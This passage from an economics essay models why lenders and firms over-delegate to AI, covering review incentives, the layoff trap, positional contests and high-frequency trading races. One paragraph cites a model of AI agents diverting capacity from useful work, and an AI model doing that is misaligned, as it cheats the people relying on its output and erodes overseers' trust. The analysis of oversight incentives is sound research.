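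The form also determines whose interests set the level of oversight when the lenders differ. Suppose oversight is worth 20 to Birch and costs it 1.5 per unit, while it is worth 10 to Ash and costs it 1 per unit. In the sum case, Birch does all the oversight because its ratio of benefit to cost is higher, even though Ash could do it for a third less. In the weakest-link case, Ash's lower ratio sets the level for both.

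In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions with players who moved in sequence. As expected, people free-rode least under weakest link and most under best shot. Moving in sequence probably helped the weakest-link groups. Varian shows that it removes the bad equilibria, because the first player can count on the second to match. Two lenders who decide at the same time can't count on this.

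Thresholds create a further problem because a contribution matters only if it is needed to reach the threshold. In an example with ten lenders from the illustrative model, each gives up b + g = 5 by keeping review, and all ten gain 6 if at least six keep it. If exactly six keep review, none of them wants to stop, because stopping would save 5 and lose 6. The other four have no reason to join. But if nobody keeps review, no lender gains by starting alone. Requiring all ten to keep review gives a weakest-link game, and requiring only one gives a best-shot game. With two lenders, these cases produced the stag hunt and chicken above, respectively.

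In practice, nobody knows how many careful lenders are enough. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) found in experiments that uncertainty about the threshold did not change contributions when the group's efforts were summed. The uncertainty was especially harmful under a weakest-link rule, where others could not make up for one low contributor. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of success, especially under that rule.

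### The delegation-verification dilemma

Hila's model concerns the professional standards in the first table. The players are people who use AI in their work. A responsible user hands over low-stakes tasks and checks the output when the stakes are high enough to need it. A delegative user aims for volume and accepts whatever seems good enough. Checking takes the user's time but benefits everyone who relies on the results. Hila therefore ranks the payoffs T > R > P > S, the prisoner's dilemma ordering.

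A second game describes norms inside a small group, such as a start-up or a team of students. Each member either discloses AI use and documents sources, or does neither. Each gets A if both disclose and B if neither does. If only one does, the discloser gets C and the other gets D. Hila assumes A > B, A > D and B > C, so each member does best by matching the other, and both do best when both disclose. This is a stag hunt in the sense used above if D is at least as large as B, which Hila leaves open.

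The main difference between the games is that someone who cuts corners alone comes out ahead in the first (T > R) but not in the second (A > D). A plausible reason is that colleagues on a small team notice poor work and suffer from it directly, while the public seldom knows who checked what. As in the lenders' games, believable promises can help in the second game but not in the first.

Hila gives three principles for how individual habits produce a collective result. First, if users do not communicate, the result depends only on how many have each habit. Second, if they see each other's work or hear what others admit to, each user's next choice also depends on the people around them. Third, institutions change the payoffs through audits, disclosure rules and penalties. Hila links the principles to three possible outcomes: nearly everyone delegates, a lasting minority keeps checking, or organisations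 enforce a high standard.

The first of these outcomes can persist after it has stopped paying off. Hila writes the value of delegating as

P(n)/C + r·n,

where n is here the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take and r is the advantage of working the way others do. Past some point, errors spread and people lose the ability to judge results, so P(n) falls. Delegating can still become more attractive as long as r·n grows faster than P(n)/C shrinks.

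Hila assumes all these payoffs without measuring them, so the model shows only what follows if users rank the outcomes this way. If users valued their saved time more than the lost reliability, P would exceed R and the game would be a deadlock.

### Why a single principal cuts review

Ash might let review lapse even if Birch did not exist. Reviewing is tedious, and an employer usually cannot see how carefully a reviewer is checking. Bastani and Cachon (2025) showed that motivating reviewers becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

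Suppose the AI gets a file wrong with probability p. A reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability e, and the effort has a personal cost equivalent to e²/2 in pay. The employer pays R for each file that is correct in the end. Effort adds Rpe to the reviewer's expected pay, so the reviewer chooses e = Rp. For the reviewer to catch half the errors, R must be 0.5/p, which is 5 if the AI errs in 10% of files, 50 if it errs in 1%, and 500 if it errs in 0.1%. A reviewer who does nothing still collects nearly all of this money, because nearly all the files are already correct.

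Yin and colleagues show that no scheme based only on accuracy avoids the problem. However, the minimum they prove for the most sophisticated schemes rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. The result depends on the assumption that pay cannot be negative, which rules out heavy fines for missed errors.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational employer may respond to Bastani and Cachon's paradox. It can limit or delay its use of the AI, drop review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Dell'Acqua found a similar effect in an experiment that Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its advice blindly and judged candidates less accurately than recruiters with a weaker one.

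As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer replace the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small random share of files and pay a bonus for each planted error the reviewer corrects. With 5% of files altered and a bonus of 10, the reviewer in the example above again chooses e = 0.5, however rare real errors are, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per file. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. The scheme would help Ash manage its officers and would lower the cost of review, and therefore b. But Ash would still prefer no review if b + g remained above H/n.

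*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI unchecked, or delegate it with some checking. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. The higher success rate from working by hand is therefore worth 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 to the worker, so a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors will delegate unchecked once the task takes more than 1.4 in effort. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and recovers only 30% of the effort saved, so it would prefer work by hand even when the task takes 5 in effort, the most the example allows.

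The worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either none or all of them. A worker whose effort cost is 1.39 does every task by hand, and one whose effort cost is 1.41 delegates them all. Checking can also jump from zero to a substantial level after a small improvement in the worker's ability to spot errors. Huang and colleagues add that the change is smoother if each additional task is more costly to delegate, so the sharpness comes partly from the linear payoff, but the conflict with the employer remains in either case.

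A better AI can leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, working by hand gains the worker only 0.7, so workers with effort costs between 0.7 and 1.4 now delegate too, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. These workers have judged their own interests correctly but delegate more than the employer wants, which Huang and colleagues call rational over-delegation. Workers who overrate the AI delegate even more, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds its own model around such misjudgements.

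Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with radiology data. Working alone, one clinician diagnosed 45% of 38 cases entirely correctly. With an AI whose own diagnoses were entirely correct in 37% of cases, the clinician's figure was 39%, and each case took about a third less time. Huang and colleagues present this example as a way to estimate the model's parameters, but it does not test whether the clinician was weighing effort against accuracy, as the model assumes.

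There are therefore two layers of conflicting interests, since officers bear only part of Ash's losses and Ash bears only part of the harm to the market. Neither conflict shows that cutting review is bad for the lenders as a group. A more reliable AI raises the cost of review per error caught, which raises b, but it also makes fewer errors, which may lower H. If H falls below b, the lenders are in a deadlock.

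### Measuring the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to collect data on some of this. It covers AI companies that use AI to do AI research, and defines the *oversight gap* as the oversight the work needs minus the oversight people achieve. It separates both from *oversight capacity*, meaning the expertise, staff and tools available. A company can have plenty of capacity and still skip the review to save time or money. Shared oversight is a form of capacity, so a lender can stop using it long before it disappears.

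Several of their proposed measures would work for lenders with little change:

- Lists of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval would show where a lender has formally delegated.
- Records of how staff spend their time would reveal officers who sign files without reading them, although time spent is an imperfect guide to attention.
- Headcounts by seniority would track capacity.
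- Defect rates, broken down by how much review each output received, would come closest to measuring the gap itself. If defects rise while review stays constant, the work needs more oversight than before.

Defect rates are also among the hardest measures to collect. Companies would have to agree on what counts as a defect and as a review, and some errors surface late, since a bad loan may take years to default. Chan and colleagues rate the commercial sensitivity of defect rates as moderate to high because they could expose poor oversight. They rate the sensitivity of surveys on AI's role in high-stakes decisions as high.

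They therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals suit the parts of oversight that add up across firms, such as the number of experienced officers. But where oversight is only as strong as its weakest link, totals would hide the one careless lender that determines the outcome, so a regulator would need each firm's figures even if the public saw only the totals.

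## Economic models in which firms automate too much

The illustrative model assumes the shared harm H without estimating it. Economists have studied a related harm that they can calculate from wages and spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, describes firms that save money by replacing workers with AI. The workers they lay off are also customers, so each firm's layoffs reduce its rivals' sales. Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* compares this to the economist John Maynard Keynes's worry that wages are a cost to each business but also the income its customers spend. Falk and Tsoukalas's model is closer to the case of Ash and Birch than the race models above are, because it is about firms that use AI.

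### How the layoff trap works

In the model, N identical firms sell in one sector. A task costs the wage w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Workers spend a share λ of their income in the sector. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, for example from a new job or from benefits. Each automated task therefore removes

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

from spending in the sector. The firms divide that spending equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N in sales and its rivals lose the rest.

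Integrating AI gets harder as a firm automates more of its work. If it has already automated a share *a*, one more task costs k*a* to integrate. A firm that considers only its own profit keeps automating until the saving on the next task equals the cost of integrating it plus the firm's own share of the lost sales, s = k*a* + ℓ/N. It therefore automates a share

(s − ℓ/N)/k.

Firms choosing together would count the whole loss ℓ and stop at

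(s − ℓ)/k.

The gap between these two rates is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

Both rates must lie between 0 and 1, and the last formula holds when neither equals 0 or 1. The first formula does not include rivals' choices, so a firm's best rate does not depend on them.

Let w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and N = 7. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.7 but reduces spending across all seven firms by 0.35, of which the automating firm loses only 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its work, although they would all earn the most if each automated 35%.

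Suppose all seven firms automate 35% of their work and one moves to 65%. It gains 0.045 per unit of work, where a unit is the amount of work that costs 1 in wages. Its six rivals lose 0.015 each, or 0.09 together. If all seven move, each gains 0.045 from its own move and loses 0.09 from the others' moves, so every firm ends up 0.045 worse off. Workers lose more, as their income, including whatever displaced workers recover, falls 28%, from 0.755 to 0.545 per unit of work.

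The joint optimum of 35% is based only on profits. Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a planner who cares about workers' income. In this example, a planner who gave one third of the weight to workers' income and two thirds to profits would allow no automation. They find that more productive AI widens the gap and that an agreement must include every firm to close it. Of the policies they compare, only a tax on automation fully corrects it.

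### Cheaper AI can end the firms' dilemma

If integration costs nothing (k = 0), a firm gains s − ℓ/N from each task it automates, whatever its rivals do. It therefore automates either everything or nothing, and full automation is dominant when ℓ/N is less than s. If s is also less than ℓ, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It is the basic delegation game with b = s, H = ℓ and no relative gain.

For example, if the cost of AI rises to 0.8, automating a task saves only 0.2. Each firm gains 0.15 per task by automating, but if all of them automate, each loses 0.15 per task. At the original cost of 0.3, the saving of 0.7 is larger than the whole loss of 0.35, so the game is a deadlock and all the firms are better off under full automation.

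Falk and Tsoukalas's prisoner's dilemma therefore arises only if AI is cheaper than workers, but not by much. In Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*, Tsoukalas warns that the incentive to automate grows as AI gets cheaper. This is true for each firm, but a larger saving also raises the level of automation that is best for firms jointly, and by the same amount. Once firms have automated everything, further improvements in AI can only narrow the gap between actual automation and that level.

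Easier integration has a similar effect. In the seven-firm example, lowering k from 1 to 0.65 widens the gap from 30 to 46 percentage points, because each firm automates all its work while the joint optimum is 54%. At k = 0.35, the joint optimum is also 100%, so the gap disappears and the firms no longer have a dilemma, although their workers lose the most.

The sign of the harm depends on η. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, η exceeds 1 and ℓ is negative. Layoffs then raise spending, but each firm gets only 1/N of the benefit, so firms automate too little. With η = 1.2, they automate 71% of their work, when 80% would be best for them jointly. The illustrative model assumed that H is never negative, which rules out this case.

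### Harms that even a single firm ignores

A monopolist would bear all of ℓ, so the gap is zero when N = 1. Other economists describe harms to a firm's own workers, and a monopolist has no more reason to count these than a small firm does.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace workers but hardly more productive than they were. Unlike a much better technology, it doesn't lower costs enough to create much demand for other kinds of work. It still adds a little to total income as long as the displaced workers were earning no more than they could earn elsewhere.

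Firms can automate too much when workers' pay includes a *rent*, meaning pay above what they could earn in their next-best job. Suppose a worker earns 1, could earn 0.6 elsewhere, and could be replaced by an AI system that costs 0.9. Automating saves the firm 0.1 but costs the worker 0.4, so their combined income falls by 0.3. The firm would automate even if it had no competitors.

Firms also tend to automate jobs that pay rents, because they save most by replacing workers whose pay is high for what they do. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies this effect in American data from 1980 to 2016. It attributes 52% of the increase in inequality between groups of workers to automation, and about a fifth of that share to the loss of rents. It also estimates that the inefficient loss of rents offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation. These estimates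 concern earlier technologies, so they show that the effect can be large but don't measure its size for today's AI.

Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, assume that displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime. Firms compare present and future profits at the market rate of interest. A displaced worker who has run out of savings and cannot borrow needs income now much more urgently than that rate implies. Firms ignore this difference, so they automate too fast. A government that cannot fully compensate the workers would therefore slow automation even if it had no wish to redistribute income. In the 2022 working-paper version, they estimate that the best policy would raise welfare by 4% and find important gains from slowing automation even with generous social insurance.

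Only Falk and Tsoukalas's lost-demand model describes a social dilemma among principals, because an agreement among all the firms could eliminate the excess automation and would raise their profits. Firms would have no reason to agree to protect workers' rents or to delay automation until workers had found new jobs, because both would reduce profits.

### Lower prices

Falk and Tsoukalas assume that workers spend a fixed share of their income in the sector, regardless of its prices. Lower prices therefore never attract spending from other sectors.

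Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* criticises a similar scenario from Citrini Research, in which layoffs and falling spending reinforce each other and nothing naturally stops the spiral. Albrecht argues that prices would stop it, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. This objection is weaker against Falk and Tsoukalas's model, in which firms settle at a definite rate of automation instead of entering a spiral, but it does matter for their measure of welfare.

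They concede that more productive AI lowers prices, so each dollar buys more, and that their welfare measure understates this gain because it adds up money incomes. A similar problem arises even in their basic model, where AI and people produce the same amount. When firms automate, output stays the same while spending on it falls, so the price must fall.

In the seven-firm example, raising automation from 35% to 65% reduces each firm's revenue by 0.105 per unit of work and its costs by 0.06, so its profit falls by 0.045. Buyers as a group pay 0.105 less for the same goods. The firms' entire gain from joint restraint therefore comes from higher prices, as it would in a cartel.

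Counting the buyers' savings does not make the extra automation harmless. Workers lose 0.21, firms lose 0.045 and buyers save 0.105, which leaves a net loss of 0.15 per unit of work. The fall in spending cancels out of this total, because the revenue that firms lose is the money that buyers save. If displaced workers recover income only by doing other work, one more automated task benefits everyone together only if

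ηw > c + k*a*.

In words, the worker must earn more in the next job than it costs to run and integrate the AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of rents uses the same comparison. The firms in Falk and Tsoukalas's model do face a dilemma, but society as a whole loses because people are moved into less valuable work at too high a cost.

Falk and Tsoukalas check whether two other market forces would close the gap. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the equilibrium rate in the example would fall only from 65% to 61%. Falling wages also reduce the gap, because a displaced worker who earned less takes less spending out of the sector, but wages must fall close to the cost of AI before they prevent automation altogether.

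### The same demand link as a stag hunt

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the most direct published reply, keeps the link between pay and spending but changes the choice firms face. In its model, local businesses such as law offices and design studios already use AI, and each can keep a full team of specialists or replace some or all of it with pay-per-use AI. The team's salaries don't vary with sales, but a firm with a team keeps more of each dollar it sells. A team is therefore worth its cost only if the market is large enough, and the market is larger when other firms keep their teams.

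Suppose a team costs 10. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 75% of its sales and a firm without one keeps 30%. Each firm sells 26 if all of them have teams and 20 if none do, and no firm is large enough to change these figures by itself. If all keep their teams, each earns 0.75 × 26 − 10 = 9.5, and a firm that automated alone would earn 0.30 × 26 = 7.8. If all automate, each earns 0.30 × 20 = 6, and a firm that kept its team alone would earn 0.75 × 20 − 10 = 5. The game is a stag hunt because no firm gains by being the only one to switch in either case. If sales rise steadily with the share of firms that keep teams, a firm expects to earn more by keeping its team when it expects more than 37% of the others to do so.

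Improving the AI changes the game even if everything else stays the same:

| Share of sales that an automated firm keeps | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Harmony: every firm keeps its team |
| 25% to 36.5% | Stag hunt |
| 36.5% to 47.5% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 47.5% | Deadlock: every firm automates and profits from it |

According to Banerjee and Wang, Falk and Tsoukalas's result falls in the range where the effect on demand is too weak to reverse each firm's preference for automating. Falk and Tsoukalas find that spending by owners reduces the problem, but Banerjee and Wang find that local ownership can make both outcomes stable under a wider range of conditions, because an automated firm sends more of each sales dollar to an AI supplier outside the region, whoever owns the firm.

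Which model fits better depends largely on how a firm pays its staff. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms save a wage on every task they automate. Ash pays its loan officers a salary however many applications arrive, so it is more like the teams in Banerjee and Wang's model. If Ash lost enough business, it might lay off officers even if its AI had not improved.

### What displaced workers earn next

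Re-employment weakens both versions of the demand argument. In the stag hunt above, suppose displaced workers quickly replace half their lost pay and spend it locally. The market then shrinks only to 23 when all firms automate. A firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn 7.25 instead of 6.9, so the bad equilibrium disappears. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, re-employment reduces the gap but removes it only at η = 1.

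They expect η to stay below 1 because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting earnings losses. According to Boston University, they also argue that AI may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them. But evidence about displaced workers alone could understate η for the whole economy, because automation may also create jobs or raise pay for other people.

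*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the labour market always clears, so AI takes over tasks without reducing the number of people in work. In this model, automation can reduce workers' spending only by lowering wages. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, finds that forecasts of job disruption differ sharply, partly because they rest on different assumptions about how well workers and firms will adapt.

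Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, shows how much such assumptions matter in a model where prices, wages, saving and the capital stock all adjust. In a pessimistic scenario, the amount of automation that firms choose cuts long-run consumption from 1.25 to 0.61. With the same amount of automation, consumption is 1.16 if AI helps people move into skilled work instead of hindering them.

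In a more optimistic scenario, where AI is more productive and makes less existing capital obsolete, consumption rises from 1.25 to 1.47, but the average consumption of low-skilled households with little wealth still falls from 0.84 to 0.70. Bayraktar calls the pessimistic scenario a stress test and warns against attributing its losses to weak demand alone. A rough comparison with American data places the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios.

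Boston University acknowledges that detecting the layoff trap would take more displacement than has occurred so far. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. But an ordinary recession would look much the same, especially if firms blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, as one reader of Unpopular Front suspects they do.

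### Lost demand and lost oversight

A lender that stops reviewing loans saves b and bears H/n, its share of the damage to shared oversight, just as a firm in the layoff trap saves s and bears ℓ/N, its share of the lost demand. Lenders can therefore delegate too much. Falk and Tsoukalas can calculate ℓ from a wage, a rate of spending and a rate of re-employment, but there is no similar formula for H.

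The two harms also come from different acts. If Ash replaces ten clerks with AI but still has an officer read every file, it reduces local spending and leaves its oversight intact. Birch keeps all its officers but gives them so many files that they sign without reading, which removes effective review without reducing anyone's income. Someone who counted only lost jobs would identify Ash as the problem and miss Birch.

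Automating more tasks does not necessarily increase loss of control either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that divert part of their capacity from useful work. If firms keep the same amount of AI, automating more tasks can reduce this diversion because useful work becomes more rewarding for the agents, but installing more AI can cancel the improvement.

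The case against lost oversight is stronger in one respect, because a fault that goes unnoticed for lack of reviewers usually produces no matching gain, while the revenue that firms lose in the layoff trap is money their customers save. But firms always bear the lost sales themselves, and lenders have no reason to agree on restraint when the harm from lost oversight falls on borrowers.

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms have a dominant strategy because every automated task removes the same amount of spending. Oversight may instead depend on the least careful lender or on a minimum number of careful ones, so Banerjee and Wang's stag hunt may fit it better.

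Banerjee and Wang also find that even when all firms would be better off with teams, restoring them may not be worth the cost if too few remain. The same could be true of human review, because a lender that has dismissed its loan officers must recruit and train new ones. Keeping human review might have been best for all the lenders, but rebuilding it after most had given it up could cost more than it was worth.

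## Relative gains that cancel out

Firms in the basic layoff-trap model save money by automating but win no customers from each other. Ash, however, expects to win some of Birch's borrowers if it answers applications faster. In the illustrative model, this benefit is the relative gain g. It gives each lender another reason to delegate but does not increase their combined earnings.

### Positional goods

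In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term *positional good* for something whose value depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. Robert Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) illustrates the idea with two choices. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most say they would choose four weeks of holiday where others get six rather than two weeks where others get one. Housing is therefore more positional than leisure. If everyone works longer to pay for a bigger house, they all lose free time and nobody's house moves up in rank.

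A *positional externality* is the harm that one person's purchase does to others by changing what they are compared with. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) gives the example of some job candidates wearing expensive tailored suits, which makes the other candidates look worse. The harm need not involve envy, since, as Frank points out, a family that spends less on housing than its community does may have to send its children to below-average schools.

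An arms race of this kind requires one good to be more positional than another. Frank argues that if having fewer consumer goods than a rival hurt a country as much as having fewer weapons, the country would have no reason to shift money from one to the other. The blog post *Mea Culpa* withdraws an earlier complaint that Frank had no data on such differences, and cites a 2007 survey by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson. Swedes in the survey cared a lot about how their cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their cars' safety compared.

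Lenders may face a similar imbalance. A borrower can easily see whether Ash or Birch answers first but can hardly tell which reads files more carefully, so lenders can win customers more easily through speed than through careful review.

### Why g drops out of the total

Suppose three of ten lenders delegate and g = 3. Each delegating lender compares itself with nine others, two of which also delegate, so it gains 3 × (1 − 2/9), or about 2.33. The three together gain 7. Each of the seven careful lenders has three delegating rivals out of nine and loses 3 × 3/9 = 1, so together they lose 7. The gains and losses cancel for any number of delegating lenders, because each decision to delegate adds 3 to that lender's total and takes 1/3 from each of its nine rivals.

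Relative gains can determine what the lenders do even when they cancel out. In the earlier example with b = 2, g = 3 and H = 8, both lenders delegated and each ended up with −6, and neither took any borrowers from the other. Without the relative gain, a lender would gain 2 by delegating and bear 4 of the damage, so both would keep review.

If borrowers also rewarded careful review, g would shrink. Let v be what a lender gains by being more careful than its rivals. Delegating then pays only if

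b + g − v > H/n.

In the example, both lenders keep review whenever v is above 1. Anything that lets borrowers see which lender is careful therefore weakens the pressure to compete on speed.

The relative gains cancel in the total, but one lender can still come out ahead. Suppose Ash has a faster agent and takes 7 from Birch even when both delegate. Ash then gets 2 − 8 + 7 = 1 and Birch gets 2 − 8 − 7 = −13. If both kept review, the pair would be better off by 12 but Ash would be worse off by 1, so Ash would refuse to keep review unless Birch paid it. *Cardinal Sins?* finds something similar in a model of competition for status, where the spending that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than they were when competing.

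### A contest for a fixed prize

In the illustrative model, a lender either delegates or does not. In a contest model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each rival instead chooses how much to give up to win a single prize worth V. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total given up, and no rival gets back what it gave up.

If a rival spends e and everyone together spends S, its chance of winning is e/S. Spending one more unit raises that chance by about (S − e)/S². The rival therefore keeps spending until

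V(S − e)/S² = 1.

With n equal rivals, S is n times e, so each spends

(n − 1)V/n².

| Rivals, with V = 100 | Each spends | All spend | Each expects, after spending | Each would expect if nobody spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

In both cases the rivals have equal chances of winning, as they would if nobody spent anything. But zero spending is not an equilibrium, because the first rival to spend even a tiny amount would take the whole prize. Adding rivals reduces what each one spends but increases the total wasted.

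The spending can represent the oversight that each competitor gives up. Suppose Ash and Birch compete for business worth 100, and each can answer faster by cutting review that it values. Each cuts review worth 25 to it, and they still split the business evenly.

This calculation leaves out harm to the other lender. If each unit of review that one lender gives up also costs the other 1 through weaker shared oversight, each still gives up 25, because neither can change the damage the other does to it. Each now expects 50 − 25 − 25 = 0, so the contest destroys the whole value of the business.

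How much the rivals waste also depends on how strongly customers respond. If the chances of winning depend on the square root of each rival's spending, two rivals spend 25 in total instead of 50. Lenders would therefore give up much less review in a market where borrowers care only a little about speed than in one where the fastest lender nearly always wins.

### More productive AI in the layoff trap

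Falk and Tsoukalas add a relative gain to their model by letting AI produce more than the worker it replaces. In this extension of *The AI Layoff Trap*, a person produces one unit per task and AI produces φ units, where φ is at least 1. Automating one more task now has an additional effect on a firm's revenue, which takes three steps to work out:

1. The firm's output rises by φ − 1.
2. At the market price p, the extra output sells for p(φ − 1).
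3. Total spending does not rise to pay for it, so the price falls slightly for every firm. With N equal firms, 1/N of the extra revenue comes out of the firm's own other sales and the rest comes from its rivals.

The firm's market-share gain from the task is therefore

p(φ − 1)(1 − 1/N).

This gain adds to the saving on wages. A firm keeps automating until the two together equal the cost of integrating the next task plus its own share of the lost demand.

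In the seven-firm example, suppose each firm has one unit of work, spending from outside the sector is 10, and AI produces 10% more than a person. If all the firms automate 65% of their work, as they did before, the price is about 1.60, and a firm that automated one more task would take 1.60 × 0.1 × 6/7, or about 0.14, from its rivals. All seven therefore automate more, stopping at about 78%.

Joint profits are still highest at 35% automation. Together, the firms take in what customers spend, and in this model spending depends on workers' income, not on how much the firms produce. If all the firms produce more, the price falls in proportion. At 65% automation, each firm earns slightly more than if none had automated, but at 78% each earns less. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. A charge on automation that covered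 only the lost demand would be too low to correct it.

Cheaper AI does not widen the gap in this way, so the effect of better AI on the dilemma depends on whether it mainly lowers a firm's costs or helps the firm outsell rivals.

### A speed race among machines

Financial markets provide the best-measured case of machines competing over speed. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) trace this competition to the fact that exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago. Offers elsewhere to sell funds that track the index are now too cheap. Fast trading firms all see this at the same moment, and some rush to buy at the old price while the firms that made the offers rush to cancel them. A lead of a few millionths of a second decides who gets the money. Economists call profiting from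 such a lead *latency arbitrage*.

Firms that post offers expect to lose some of these races. To cover the losses, they widen the *spread*, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so ordinary investors pay for the race. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm must invest in speed to protect itself and all of them pay for it.

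Budish and colleagues estimated that the trade between S&P 500 futures and a matching fund was worth about $75 million a year, but the total cost of all such races can't be estimated from one trade. Ordinary market records don't help because they omit orders that arrived too late. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete messages for its 350 largest companies, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

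| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | About 22% |
| Value of an average race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the six most successful firms | About 82% |
| Cost to trading outside races | About 0.5 basis points, or £5 per £100,000 traded |
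| Fall in the cost of trading if the races ended | 17% |
| Total at stake in share markets worldwide | About $5 billion a year |

The last figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange, so it is much less certain than the counts of races. *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* later estimated the harm to liquidity (the ease of trading at low cost) at 17% to 33%, depending on the measure.

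These estimates measure the profits from races, which are mostly a transfer from other traders. They leave out the waste, which is what firms spend on microwave links, undersea cables, special hardware and skilled staff to win those profits. In Tullock's contest model, six equal firms competing for $5 billion would spend five sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion. However, real firms are not equal, and nobody has shown that they follow the formula.

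Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second. A lead of a few microseconds would then usually be worthless. Automated trading could continue without the race for speed, which comes from a rule that rewards tiny leads.

Cryptocurrency markets show signs of the same race. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) finds that on the Binance exchange, the delay between the first and second steps of a common type of arbitrage trade fell from mostly 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profits per trade also fell, which led the researchers to suspect that competition had increased.

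Nobody can review a trade in ten millionths of a second, so firms in such a race can only set limits in advance and check the results afterwards. The London study does not measure how much oversight firms lose as a result. Lenders have more time for review, since few borrowers would notice if an answer took a minute longer, and many might accept an extra day.

### Gains that reach customers

The main objection to treating rivalry as waste is that rivalry also improves what customers get, and these improvements remain when rivals match each other. A borrower who moves from Birch to Ash for a faster answer gets the money sooner. Firms competing to cut costs lower their prices, and competing laboratories may find a treatment years earlier, even though only one of them gets the patent.

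Financial markets also produced such benefits. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads. Aquilina and colleagues agree that moving from trading floors to computers made trading cheaper, but add that most of the fall in costs appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Over the decade before their paper, firms went from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and even billionths. As a technology matures, a larger share of its benefit can therefore come from gaining an advantage over rivals. Cutting a loan decision from ten days to one may save a small business, whereas cutting it from ten minutes to five helps the borrower very little but could still decide which lender gets the loan.

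Suppose a lender gains 5 by delegating (b + g = 5) and the shared harm is H = 3. With two lenders, each bears only 1.5 of the harm from its own choice, so both delegate regardless of how the 5 is split between b and g. Only b determines whether this is bad for the group. Now suppose each act of delegating also gives customers a net benefit of 2.

| Relative share of the lender's gain | b | Effect on lenders together (b − H) | Effect on lenders and customers (b + 2 − H) |
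|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | +1 | +3 |
| 60% | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 100% | 0 | −3 | −1 |

In the middle row, the lenders are in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all gain from an agreement to keep human review, but their customers would lose more than the lenders gained. If weaker review harmed customers more than faster service helped them, the last column would be lower than the one before it, and the case for restraint would be stronger than it is based on the lenders' payoffs alone.

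Competition can also create this conflict by forcing lenders to pass savings on to customers. With b = 2 and H = 1, the lenders are in a deadlock. If competition makes them pass on 1.5 of each saving through lower interest rates, they keep only 0.5, less than the harm, and the deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Lenders and borrowers together still gain 1 per act of delegating. A fall in lenders' profits after they all automate is therefore weak evidence that they have automated too much.

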